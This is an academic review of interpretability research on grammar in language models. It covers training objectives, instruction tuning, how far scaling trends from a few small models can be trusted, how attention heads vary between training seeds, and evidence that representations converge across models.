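Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, included four of the Ettin pairs in a behavioural test of "let alone" and three similar expressions. To test form, they checked whether models are sensitive to where these expressions can't appear. For example, "let alone" needs a negation, so "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd, while the same sentence with "and" is fine. A model passes if removing the negation lowers the probability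 of the "let alone" sentence by a larger factor than that of the "and" sentence.

The test of meaning measured whether "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" leads a model to predict that the tiny rock is easier to lift. It compared this sentence with a version that has "or" in place of "let alone", so that a model couldn't pass by using only facts about rocks. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

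| Parameters | Form, masked | Form, causal | Meaning, masked | Meaning, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68M | 92.9 | 96.3 | 32.0 | 44.4 |
| 150M | 94.8 | 97.1 | 78.0 | 49.7 |
| 400M | 90.0 | 98.4 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| 1B | 91.9 | 91.1 | 71.9 | 92.2 |

The causal model did better on form at three of the four sizes, the opposite of what would be expected from the BLiMP regression. The differences are modest, though, and Scivetti and colleagues warn that masked and causal scores are not directly comparable. There is also no sign that scores on form improve with size in this range.

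The results on meaning show that comparing a single pair of models can be misleading. At 150 million parameters, the masked model scores 28 points higher than the causal model, but at 1 billion the causal model scores 20 points higher. The masked model's score falls from 93.3 to 71.9 percent between the two largest sizes, and a different scoring method gives a similar drop. A regression across all 36 models in the study found that parameter count had a significant effect on meaning scores, but the training objective did not.

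Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, ran a second controlled comparison. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of the same English text, then fine-tuned each for various tasks. Masked training generally gave better results for classifying sentences and answering questions, but causal training did as well or better for labelling individual words, such as finding names. The researchers suggest that labelling words depends less on context from both sides.

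If so, the objective should matter little for properties visible in a single word, such as the plural in "keys", and more for relations between words. The study doesn't test this directly, because finding names isn't a grammatical task and the researchers fine-tuned all the models with attention in both directions. Unlike probing, this fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the scores show what a model can learn to do with further training.

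Probing results from models that weren't trained as pairs are harder to interpret. Li and Subramani report that word identity fades most in the deeper layers of masked models. Their average for masked models includes DeBERTa V3, which was trained to detect words that another network had replaced rather than to predict hidden words. The probe's accuracy on word identity falls to 30.9 percent in its last layer. BERT Base and GPT-2 Small, which are about the same size as each other, both end just above 50 percent. Another causal model with 124 million parameters, trained on different English text, reaches 65.2 percent. These figures give little reason to think that the training objective causes word identity to fade.

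### When a model changes objectives

Developers can also switch objectives partway through training. Weller and colleagues trained their finished Ettin models on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens. The converted causal models still didn't match the original masked ones. At 400 million parameters, they scored 41.4 on a search task, compared with 42.2 for the masked model. Converting masked models to text generation worked worse, and the gap grew with size, to more than 6 points at 1 billion parameters.

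Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got a more favourable result, finding that giving a causal model further masked training worked better than giving a masked model more masked training. Weller and colleagues think this is because those models had seen only 100 billion tokens, and models learn faster at first with causal training. That seems plausible, since Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that causal models were ahead early in training and that masked models later caught up on most tasks.

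Temporarily switching the training objective can leave lasting changes in a model. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained masked models on biomedical text with a causal objective, then returned to masked training. The causal period changed layers 0 to 7 far more than masked training did. These changes persisted even after an equally long period of masked training, and they were larger in larger models. When the researchers froze those layers during the causal period, the gains on biomedical tasks disappeared.

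The tasks were not about grammar, so it's uncertain whether the earlier causal training affected how the models represent number or case. But two masked models can differ internally because one had earlier causal training. Someone comparing a masked model with a causal one therefore needs to know each model's whole training history, including earlier objectives.

### Before and after instruction tuning

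Instruction tuning usually keeps the causal objective at first but trains the model on example conversations. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The resulting model has the same layers and attention heads as the base model but different parameter values.

Li and Subramani's appendix covers six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the accuracy (%) of linear probes in English before and after tuning.

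| Model | Inflection, start | Inflection, middle | Inflection, last layer | Word identity, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.3 → 91.0 | 95.9 → 94.4 | 93.0 → 91.4 | 59.9 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.6 → 91.7 | 96.3 → 96.0 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 72.8 → 75.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 94.2 → 94.1 | 97.4 → 97.5 | 95.3 → 95.4 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 89.7 → 89.7 | 95.9 → 95.8 | 96.5 → 96.1 | 76.3 → 75.7 |
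| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.5 → 91.5 | 96.6 → 96.4 | 95.8 → 95.7 | 78.1 → 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 → 91.3 | 97.4 → 97.4 | 96.2 → 96.7 | 74.9 → 78.3 |

Inflection is about as easy to decode after tuning as before. At the five depths Li and Subramani list, accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points in the four larger models and by at most 1.9 in the two smaller ones. Accuracy for word identity changed more, and in four of the six models it rose at the last layer.

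Tuning may disturb larger models less, and the two Qwen2.5 models fit this pattern, but the comparison is uncertain because the two smaller models already differ from their tuned versions at the start of the network. Word identity there rose by 3.1 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell by 4.0 in Gemma, but didn't change in any of the larger models. Either tuning altered the smaller models' word embeddings, or something about the probing differed between the two runs.

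Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that inflection is encoded in the same way. Li and Subramani trained a new probe for each model, so tuning could have changed the direction for "plural" without lowering accuracy. Applying the base model's probe to the tuned model would test this. The study also used ordinary sentences from a corpus, but people mostly use tuned models in conversations, where the activations may differ.

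### Encoded earlier than the output can use it

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) suggests that instruction tuning affects how information reaches the output. It examines sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary would leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John would. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer only in the first sentence.

The paper compares two ways of reading a model's intermediate layers. One is to train a probe. The other is to apply the model's own final step to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

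$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell$$

In instruction-tuned models, the second method identified a layer about ten layers later than the probe did. The mismatch between what probes could recover and what the models produced occurred mostly in sentences like the one with "promised". It persisted in larger models and increased with instruction tuning. The paper's interpretation is that the models encode the right structure but fall back on a shortcut when answering.

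We should expect some delay in any model, because researchers fit a probe to each layer separately, while $W_U$ is trained to work with the last layer. This problem affects both base and tuned models, so the contrast between them is more informative. Still, showing that the tuned models ignore information that their base versions use would require an intervention.

Findings about what can be decoded from a base model may therefore hold up better after fine-tuning than findings about its behaviour. For example, if grammatical number is decodable in the middle layers of a base model, it will probably still be decodable there in the tuned version. The layer at which information begins to affect the output is more likely to change, and so is how often the model gets difficult sentences right.

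Researchers can test more easily whether a circuit survives fine-tuning than whether it exists in a larger model, because each attention head in the base model has an exact counterpart in the tuned one. They could repeat the steering experiment in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, using the layer 13 head that carries the subject's number in the base model. If that head no longer had much effect, they could check whether another had replaced it, as happens during ordinary training.

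The same approach could help explain the number-comparison results. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models that differed from Qwen, were both instruction-tuned. Repeating the experiment on their base versions would show whether tuning caused the difference. The results would be less informative about the newest deployed models, which often go through much more reinforcement learning than models from 2024 did.

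## Why can a few small models not establish a scaling trend?

Several studies of small models report that as size increases, circuits get larger, probes get more accurate, or important features get fewer. To call such a change a scaling trend, we need to know that it is regular, that size causes it, and that it continues in larger models. A comparison of a few small models rarely shows this, for five reasons. It has few data points, and the models differ in more than size. The trend can break at a size nobody has tested, and the measurement itself can change with size. Finally, with only one training run per size, the effect of size is mixed with random variation between runs.

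### Six models and 25 models

Tigges and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a Pythia model and the number of nodes in its agreement circuit. It comes from six models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Fisher's transformation gives a rough 95 percent interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent models:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

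Here $z$ is 0.91 and the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.13$, so the interval for $z$ runs from −0.22 to 2.04. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and an almost perfect one.

The study measures the correlation between model size and circuit size on four tasks. Only the year-comparison task, with a correlation of 0.9, has a confidence interval that excludes zero (0.33 to 0.99). Larger models probably have larger circuits, since all four correlations are positive, but the tasks share the same six models, so they are not four independent tests. Averaging over a model's checkpoints makes each data point more precise but doesn't add another model. With a correlation of 0.72, it would take 8 independent models to exclude zero and 33 to exclude values below 0.5.

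The suggestion that larger models memorise German articles less has even weaker support, because it rests on one model, LLaMA, in which Drechsel and colleagues did not find some of the expected spillover.

Li and Kim had many more models, 25 in all, and found a correlation of 0.79 between the logarithm of model size and the advantage of their grammaticality probe over the models' own probabilities. The confidence interval is 0.58 to 0.90, which would be good evidence of a relationship if the models were independent.

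But they come from five families: nine are Pythia models, five are OLMo, four each are GPT-2 and Qwen3, and three are Llama. Models in a family usually share a design, a vocabulary and much of their training text. If something about Pythia's training text weakens the probe, it can weaken it in all nine Pythia models at once. A common approximation for the number of independent models that such a sample is worth is

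$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $m$ is the number of models per family, $\rho_x$ measures how similar models in the same family are in size, and $\rho_y$ measures how similar they are in whatever size doesn't explain. With an average of five models per family and both values at 0.5 (an illustration, not an estimate), the 25 models are worth about 12 or 13. The interval widens to roughly 0.41 to 0.94.

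That would still leave a clear positive relationship in these five families. The relationship is weaker evidence about a sixth family, because the slope may differ between families, and adding a tenth Pythia model would do little to show whether it does.

### Pythia and Qwen differ in more than size

A larger sample doesn't help if size varies together with something else. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. He removed attention heads one at a time, in order of importance, until a model had lost 80 percent of its performance on a task. The table shows how many heads he had to remove for each of three tasks: choosing the right name ("Mary" in the earlier example), continuing a repeated random sequence (the job of induction heads), and recalling facts that all models in the family knew.

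| Model | Names | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In the induction column, the number of heads depends much more on model family than on size. Within each family, it rises modestly from the smallest working model to the largest. Someone who compared only Pythia 1.4B with Qwen2.5 7B would conclude that circuits shrink with size, from 22 heads to 6, while a comparison of Qwen2.5 0.5B with Pythia 6.9B would lead them to conclude that circuits grow fourteenfold.

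Venkatesh attributes the difference to the design of the attention heads. Each head uses keys to determine which positions to attend to and values to determine what to copy from them. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. This sharing could concentrate a task in fewer places.

The explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from others. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a proper test would need matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 60 times as much text as Pythia. The prompts about facts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. The six models come from only two families, one with each attention design, so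 the study has just two independent observations of the design's effect.

The numbers of removals are also hard to compare. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, six heads share one set of keys and values, so removing that set disrupts all six. If each of the six removals in the induction test affected a different set, they disrupted 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia 1.4B. Six sets would also be 11 percent of the Qwen model's 56, while 22 heads are 6 percent of Pythia's 384, so the Pythia circuit would be more concentrated by that measure.

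### A task circuit or the whole model?

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on what this layer adds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has only two sets of keys and values there, so removing one disrupts half of the layer's attention. This could ruin the model's performance on almost any task. If so, the head would be important without being part of a circuit for names or facts.

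The results give some reason to suspect this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same head matters most for both tasks, although choosing between two names in a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top heads for the two tasks share their keys and values.

As a control for the name task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that the model can do without some heads, but removing a head from layer 0 could still cause general damage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began to prefer the wrong name, which is better evidence of a specific effect, since a model that had lost all relevant information should have no preference. But the wrong name occurs twice in the prompt, and a damaged model might favour repeated words. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the preference for the right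 name nearly vanished but did not reverse.

Researchers could largely settle whether the head is a general bottleneck by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text without it. If predictions became much worse everywhere, the head would be a general bottleneck. Researchers could also remove other heads from the same layer for comparison. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a control of this kind, removing random heads while keeping the number per layer the same. Different random selections gave results within about 1 percentage point of one another in OLMo 1B, but results varied widely in Pythia 1B. The paper recommends at least five random selections when the control has a large or unexpected effect.

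### Trends can break

Even a regular trend within a single model family may not continue. When Venkatesh removed the attention heads in layer 0, accuracy on facts fell by 36.4 percent in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but by 97.2 percent in the 1.5B model and 92.8 percent in the 7B model. The layer containing the most important head also changed, from layer 4 to layer 0 for facts and from layer 23 to layer 0 for names. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

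With three model sizes, we can't tell a sudden transition from a steep but gradual change. The evidence that facts become more concentrated is also inconsistent, because the smallest model needs eight removals according to the text but one according to the table. The change in location is clearer. Layer 23 is the last layer of the smallest model, so someone who assumed that important heads keep their relative depth, as the agreement head did in Gemma, would have searched at the wrong end of the larger models.

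A break can also be partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds for each setting. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. The example questions in the training data fit two rules, which are to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main clause's auxiliary there. Both rules turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" But for "The dog that can swim will bark", only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a grammatical question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

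On sentences of the second kind, models with three layers clustered around 70 percent accuracy. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. A researcher with one model of each size would probably see accuracy rise from about 70 to 100 percent, but could also see it fall to 0.

When runs fall into two groups like this, the average at size $N$ is

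$$\text{mean}(N) = p(N)\,s(N) + (1-p(N))\,f(N)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a run succeeds, and $s$ and $f$ are the average scores of successful and failed runs. The average can rise gradually because $p$ does, even if every single run jumps from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models to add long numbers. The smallest models never succeeded, so there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs did.

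They also looked at Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, the two models between which Venkatesh found his transition. They replaced the last attention layer and the output weights with random values 80 times and trained the models further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the smaller model's runs split into one group near 0 percent accuracy and another at or above 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The larger model's runs consistently scored around 25 percent or higher. This shows that a single run of the smaller model can be unrepresentative of models that size, and that a comparison with the larger model can show a jump or no jump depending on which run is used. It doesn't explain the change in layer 0, which is a different kind of result.

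### The measurement changes with size

Some apparent trends may come from the method. Longer vectors can raise a probe's accuracy, and larger dictionaries can make a sparse autoencoder split features more finely, even if the models encode grammar the same way.

A list of top weights with a fixed length also covers a smaller share of a larger model. Drechsel and colleagues compared edits by their top 1,000 weights. If one weight in 10,000 matters for an edit, about 10,900 weights would matter in GermanBERT and 321,000 in LLaMA, so the list would cover 9 percent of the weights that matter in GermanBERT and 0.3 percent in LLaMA. If many weights are nearly tied for a place on the list, small random differences determine which ones are included. Two edits that use the same weights could then have lists that overlap less in the larger model. LLaMA's overlaps were high anyway, so this doesn't undermine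 the result, but a moderate decline in overlap with model size would have been hard to interpret.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected the top 1 percent of units in each model, but using a fixed percentage can also distort comparisons between model sizes. If a mechanism needs the same number of units at every size, 1 percent of a larger model will include more units that have nothing to do with it. A fixed percentage suits a mechanism that grows with the model, while a fixed number suits one that stays the same size, and researchers are often trying to find out which kind they have. They can avoid choosing by reporting how the effect changes as they include more components, from a few to many.

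Accuracy has a ceiling of 100 percent, which can make steady improvement look like levelling off. Suppose each step up in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. Starting from 50 percent, accuracy would go to 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although the odds improve by the same factor each time. This matters for findings such as the nearly constant accuracy of probes for plural and past tense, where even the smallest models are close to the ceiling.

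### One training run per size

Most studies use one model of each size, and the developer usually trained it once. A second run with the same design and data but a different seed would give a somewhat different model. If $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations between runs of the small and the large model, and researchers average $k$ runs of each, the difference between the two sizes varies by chance with a standard deviation of

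$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2}{k}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A difference between two model sizes would then have to exceed about 2.8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With five runs of each size, a difference of 1.2 points between the averages would be enough.

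BLiMP scores can vary enough between training runs to produce an apparent scaling trend. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the effect of a warm-up on artificial brackets. On one of their training mixtures, the warm-up raised BLiMP accuracy by 0.3 points at 500 million parameters and 1.6 points at 1 billion. A straight line through these two results, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts a gain of about 3.7 points at 3 billion, but the measured effect was −0.3 points. When they repeated the experiment at 3 billion parameters with three seeds, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the scores without the warm-up differed by up to 1.6 points. That is more than the 1.3-point difference between the gains at the two smaller sizes.

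*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best public resource for measuring variation between training runs. It has ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in the parameters' starting values and in the order of the training text.

Average scores were mostly similar across runs of the same size, but in two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, training error spiked and final performance was clearly worse. These are probably the same two runs in which Yao and colleagues saw the number of important agreement neurons jump. Anyone who picked one of the ten at random would have a one-in-five chance of getting an unrepresentative model.

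Runs with similar averages can also give different answers to the same questions. On science questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally common answers, this means two runs choose the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

The results for grammar are more encouraging. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and which word depends on which, at checkpoints throughout training. Probe scores developed similarly across runs, and also across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. The correlations across sizes were 0.98 for how efficiently the models encode the properties and 0.94 for how much the encoding changes between checkpoints. The researchers conclude that small models are "strongly indicative" of larger ones in this respect.

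These correlations are so high partly because they combine all tasks and checkpoints. Every model starts out untrained and then improves, and some tasks are easier than others at every size, so two models could have a correlation near 1 and still end at quite different levels. Probe scores did improve with size. But by the end of training, models of all five sizes encoded grammatical properties about equally efficiently, while the larger ones did better on properties related to meaning. This is good evidence that decodable grammar develops in a regular way up to 410 million parameters, but it doesn't show that the same heads use it.

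### Heads vary more than vectors

The location of particular heads seems to depend much more on the seed. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models develop in training, points out that researchers usually don't know whether a circuit found in the smallest GPT-2 also exists in the next size up, or even in the same model trained with another seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads that help interpret ambiguous words in nine runs of Pythia with 14 million parameters. According to *Position*, the layers of the most important heads varied between seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous word appear at a consistent time in training but not in a consistent place in the model.

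Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation directly. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 layers up to 50 times each, and the 12-layer GPT-2 design five times. For each head $i$ in one run, they looked for the most similar head $j$ in the same layer of every other run:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_j \; \text{similarity}(i, j_n)$$

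Here $N$ is the number of runs, and similarity compares where two heads attend in the same 100 prompts. In an 8-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop in stability was larger in deeper models. The residual stream, the running vector that all layers add to, was much more stable than the heads.

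A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of a head's function carries over, because two heads can attend to mostly the same words and use them differently, or attend a little differently and do the same job. The number also depends on more than the design, since it fell with longer prompts and rose with a different training method. Still, the contrast between heads and vectors fits the evidence that probe results are more consistent across runs than the locations of heads.

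Variation between seeds also makes it harder to compare model sizes. If a head that carries grammatical number is in layer 5 of a small model and layer 9 of a larger one, the difference could be due to size or to the seed. Researchers would need several runs of the small model to know how much the head's layer varies by chance. If the variation keeps growing with depth, they would need more runs of the larger model, which is also more expensive to train.

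### From 10²¹ operations to 10²⁶

The distance between the models in these studies and the ones in everyday use is easiest to see in training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define as the number of computational operations used in training. For an ordinary transformer, a standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

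because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four when training adjusts the parameters.

Yamaguchi and colleagues note that pre-training often uses tens of trillions of tokens. A much larger model with 1 trillion parameters, for example, would need about $10^{26}$ operations to train on 17 trillion tokens. The last column of the table divides this number by each model's compute.

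| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Gap to $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model from the warm-up study | 100 billion | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 56,000 times |
| Pythia 2.8B | 300 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 20,000 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 140 times |

The gaps depend on the size chosen for the example, and compute is only a rough guide to how different two models are. A developer can use more compute to add parameters or to train on more text, and these may have different effects on how the model encodes grammar. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model with the same compute.

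With these cautions, we can work out how far a trend from the six Pythia models would have to stretch. Their compute spans a factor of 40, from the smallest to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the extrapolation to $10^{26}$ covers a further factor of 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.7 times the length of the range with data. If $x$ is the logarithm of compute and $s$ is the typical distance of the points from a fitted line, the standard error of the line at a new value $x^*$ is

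$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

For the six Pythia models, this is about $0.4s$ in the middle of the data and $3.7s$ at $10^{26}$, which is nine times as large. The calculation assumes that the line stays straight, so it doesn't account for a possible break.

### How much does consistency count for?

One reasonable reply is that researchers don't need a precise trend if a result is the same in every model they test. If a finding holds in models that differ in size, training text, vocabulary and design, those differences probably don't matter much to it within the range tested. Uncontrolled variation therefore makes agreement between models more informative, even though it makes differences in their results hard to explain.

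Li and Kim's probe, for example, found some signal of grammaticality in all 25 models. If we cautiously count each family as one observation, the result held in five out of five. If it holds in a share $q$ of all comparable families, the chance of five successes is $q^5$, which is below 5 percent when $q$ is less than 0.55. So five families are enough to make it likely that the result holds in most comparable families, but too few to make it likely that it holds in nearly all of them. If the 25 models were independent, the threshold for $q$ would be 0.89.

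"Comparable" here means open models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the calculation doesn't apply to much larger ones. The range of sizes is more relevant to those, because the signal is present from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, a thousandfold range, and generally gets stronger with size. I would be surprised if it disappeared in a model ten times larger. I also expect it in current frontier models, though with less confidence.

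The same reasoning gives some support, though less, for expecting the order of steps in a circuit to hold in larger models. That order stayed similar across Pythia models, but the evidence comes mostly from one family and covers fewer sizes. The reasoning gives almost no support for predicting how many heads a frontier model uses for agreement, or which layers they are in. The number of heads already varies between families at the same model size, and their locations vary even between training runs of the same model.

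## What would justify carrying a finding from one model to another?

An attention head that carries grammatical number can be in different layers in two training runs of the same model. A claim about its exact location may therefore fail in another run, while a claim about what it does might hold even in a much larger model. Researchers first have to decide which part of a finding they expect to carry over. The best justification would then be a correct prediction about a larger model, based on smaller models that vary in size, training text and seed. Nobody seems to have tried this for grammar, but most of the necessary methods exist.

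### Five ways for two heads to match

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott treats models as members of a population that differ in design, starting parameters and training data. Trott proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model might correspond to one in another. The table applies these axes to a 1-back head, also called a previous-token head.

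| Axis | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component with the same job | Both models have a head that looks back one token |
| Developmental | The time at which it forms | The head appears after about 2 billion training tokens |
| Positional | Its layer or relative depth | The head is about halfway through the network |
| Relational | Its connections to other components | The head supplies information to an induction head in a later layer |
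| Configurational | Its geometry | The head's weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott argues that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but that a match on the others makes it more credible that two circuits are the same. Among the findings about grammar, the agreement heads in the three Gemma models match in function and relative depth, while the filler-gap mechanisms match in function but not in depth.

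Trott also suggests that mechanisms are most likely to recur if they operate on the tokens themselves, rather than on categories people have invented, and directly help predict text. A 1-back head meets both conditions. A head that finds a verb's subject is less likely to recur, because "subject" is a linguist's category and a model may divide up sentences differently.

### When 1-back heads form, and where

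To try out the developmental and positional axes, Trott used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine seeds of each size. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 checkpoints. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's 1-back attention is the average

$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_2$, for example, is the share of its attention that the head at the second token gives to the first. Trott then took the highest value among all the heads in a model.

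Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same time in all four sizes, around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). A single curve accounted for 95 percent of the variance across models and checkpoints. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. As with the probe scores in *PolyPythias*, the correlations are this high partly because every model starts out untrained.

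The location was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, the middle layers tended to have the highest values, but not reliably.

Larger models developed 1-back attention earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak. For each unit increase in log parameter count, the onset measure fell by 0.18, the slope rose by 0.01 and the peak rose by 0.07 (all p < 0.001).

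Some of this size effect may come from taking the maximum over more heads in larger models. Pythia has 48 heads at 70 million parameters and 384 at 410 million. If every head had an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a strong 1-back head, 38 percent of the smaller models would have at least one, compared with 98 percent of the larger ones. Comparing the same number of randomly chosen heads from each model would show how much of the effect remains.

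The experiment also measured only where heads attend. As Trott acknowledges, it didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it doesn't establish a match on the functional axis.

Trott answers the objection that 1-back heads are too simple by arguing that researchers should start where generalising is easiest, because failure there would be a bad sign for everything else. That is reasonable, but it also means that success would provide little evidence about how models find grammatical subjects.

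A more basic objection is that interpretability should describe individual models without trying to generalise. Trott replies that the field does look for universal circuits, and that its work would be much easier if they existed. Automated tools might one day analyse every new model from scratch, but researchers would still need a way to describe similarities among the results. Trott concedes that few developers release several seeds or checkpoints, which makes generalisation harder to study but no less important. Pythia and OLMo 2 already make some of this research possible.

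### The case for convergence

Proponents of the strong form of the universality hypothesis usually argue that models' internal representations converge because the models learn from similar data and face similar prediction problems. In a well-known version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, representations also become more alike as models become more capable.

The strongest evidence for grammar comes from *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), which studied subject-verb agreement in six models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, Schiffman looked for directions in the last word's vector that varied a lot between prompts and strongly affected the choice of verb. In all six, a single direction in the later layers stood out.

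Schiffman measured agreement as the probability that a prompt with a plural subject favours plural verbs more than a prompt with a singular subject does, so guessing would score 0.5. Keeping only this direction left the score at 0.91 or higher, and removing it lowered the score to 0.25 or less. Reversing it made models choose the wrong verb. For example, the probability of "are" after "The key next to the cabinets" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

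A prompt's position along this direction was also similar across models, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between families. However, the direction is close to the output, and a prompt's position on it largely reflects which verb the model is about to choose. Two models that choose similar verbs would show a correlation even if they found the subject in different ways. The result is good evidence that models up to 32 billion parameters share the last step, but much weaker evidence that they share the earlier steps.

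Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested whether a larger model can continue a smaller one's computation. They ran text through the earlier layers of a small model, converted the resulting vectors with a linear map, and let the later layers of a larger model from the same family finish the prediction. With GPT-2 Small and Medium, the combination had a prediction error of 3.08, close to the small model's 3.07 but worse than the larger model's 2.77. With Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the combination's error was 3.28, well above the 2B model's 2.52 and the 9B model's 2.36. A linear map therefore captures much of what the models share, but the combination still predicts considerably worse than the larger model alone.

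Chen and colleagues found that structural features transferred more consistently than semantic ones between the two GPT-2 models. To identify structural features, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that a sentence about buying fruit might become one about fostering pets. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version. They suggest that larger models mainly use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. If so, grammar should carry over better than most things a model learns. But their structural features include ones such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and the two models come from the same family.

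### What feature comparisons can show

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features that sparse autoencoders learned from different models. They paired features from two models if they were active on the same tokens, then checked whether the paired features had a similar arrangement in each model. The arrangements were highly similar in the middle layers of several pairs of models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. But they discarded feature pairs that shared no keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs for punctuation and spaces. They therefore showed this similarity only for features with a good match, which may be a minority.

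*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. It explained 96.6 percent as much of the variance in activations as separate dictionaries did. Its features' activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features matched after separate training. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because training rewards the dictionary for using the same features to reconstruct the activations of all four models.

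A failure to match features is also weak evidence that two models differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, and only 30 percent of the features were shared. If autoencoders for one model differ this much, a difference between autoencoders for two models may not reflect any difference between the models.

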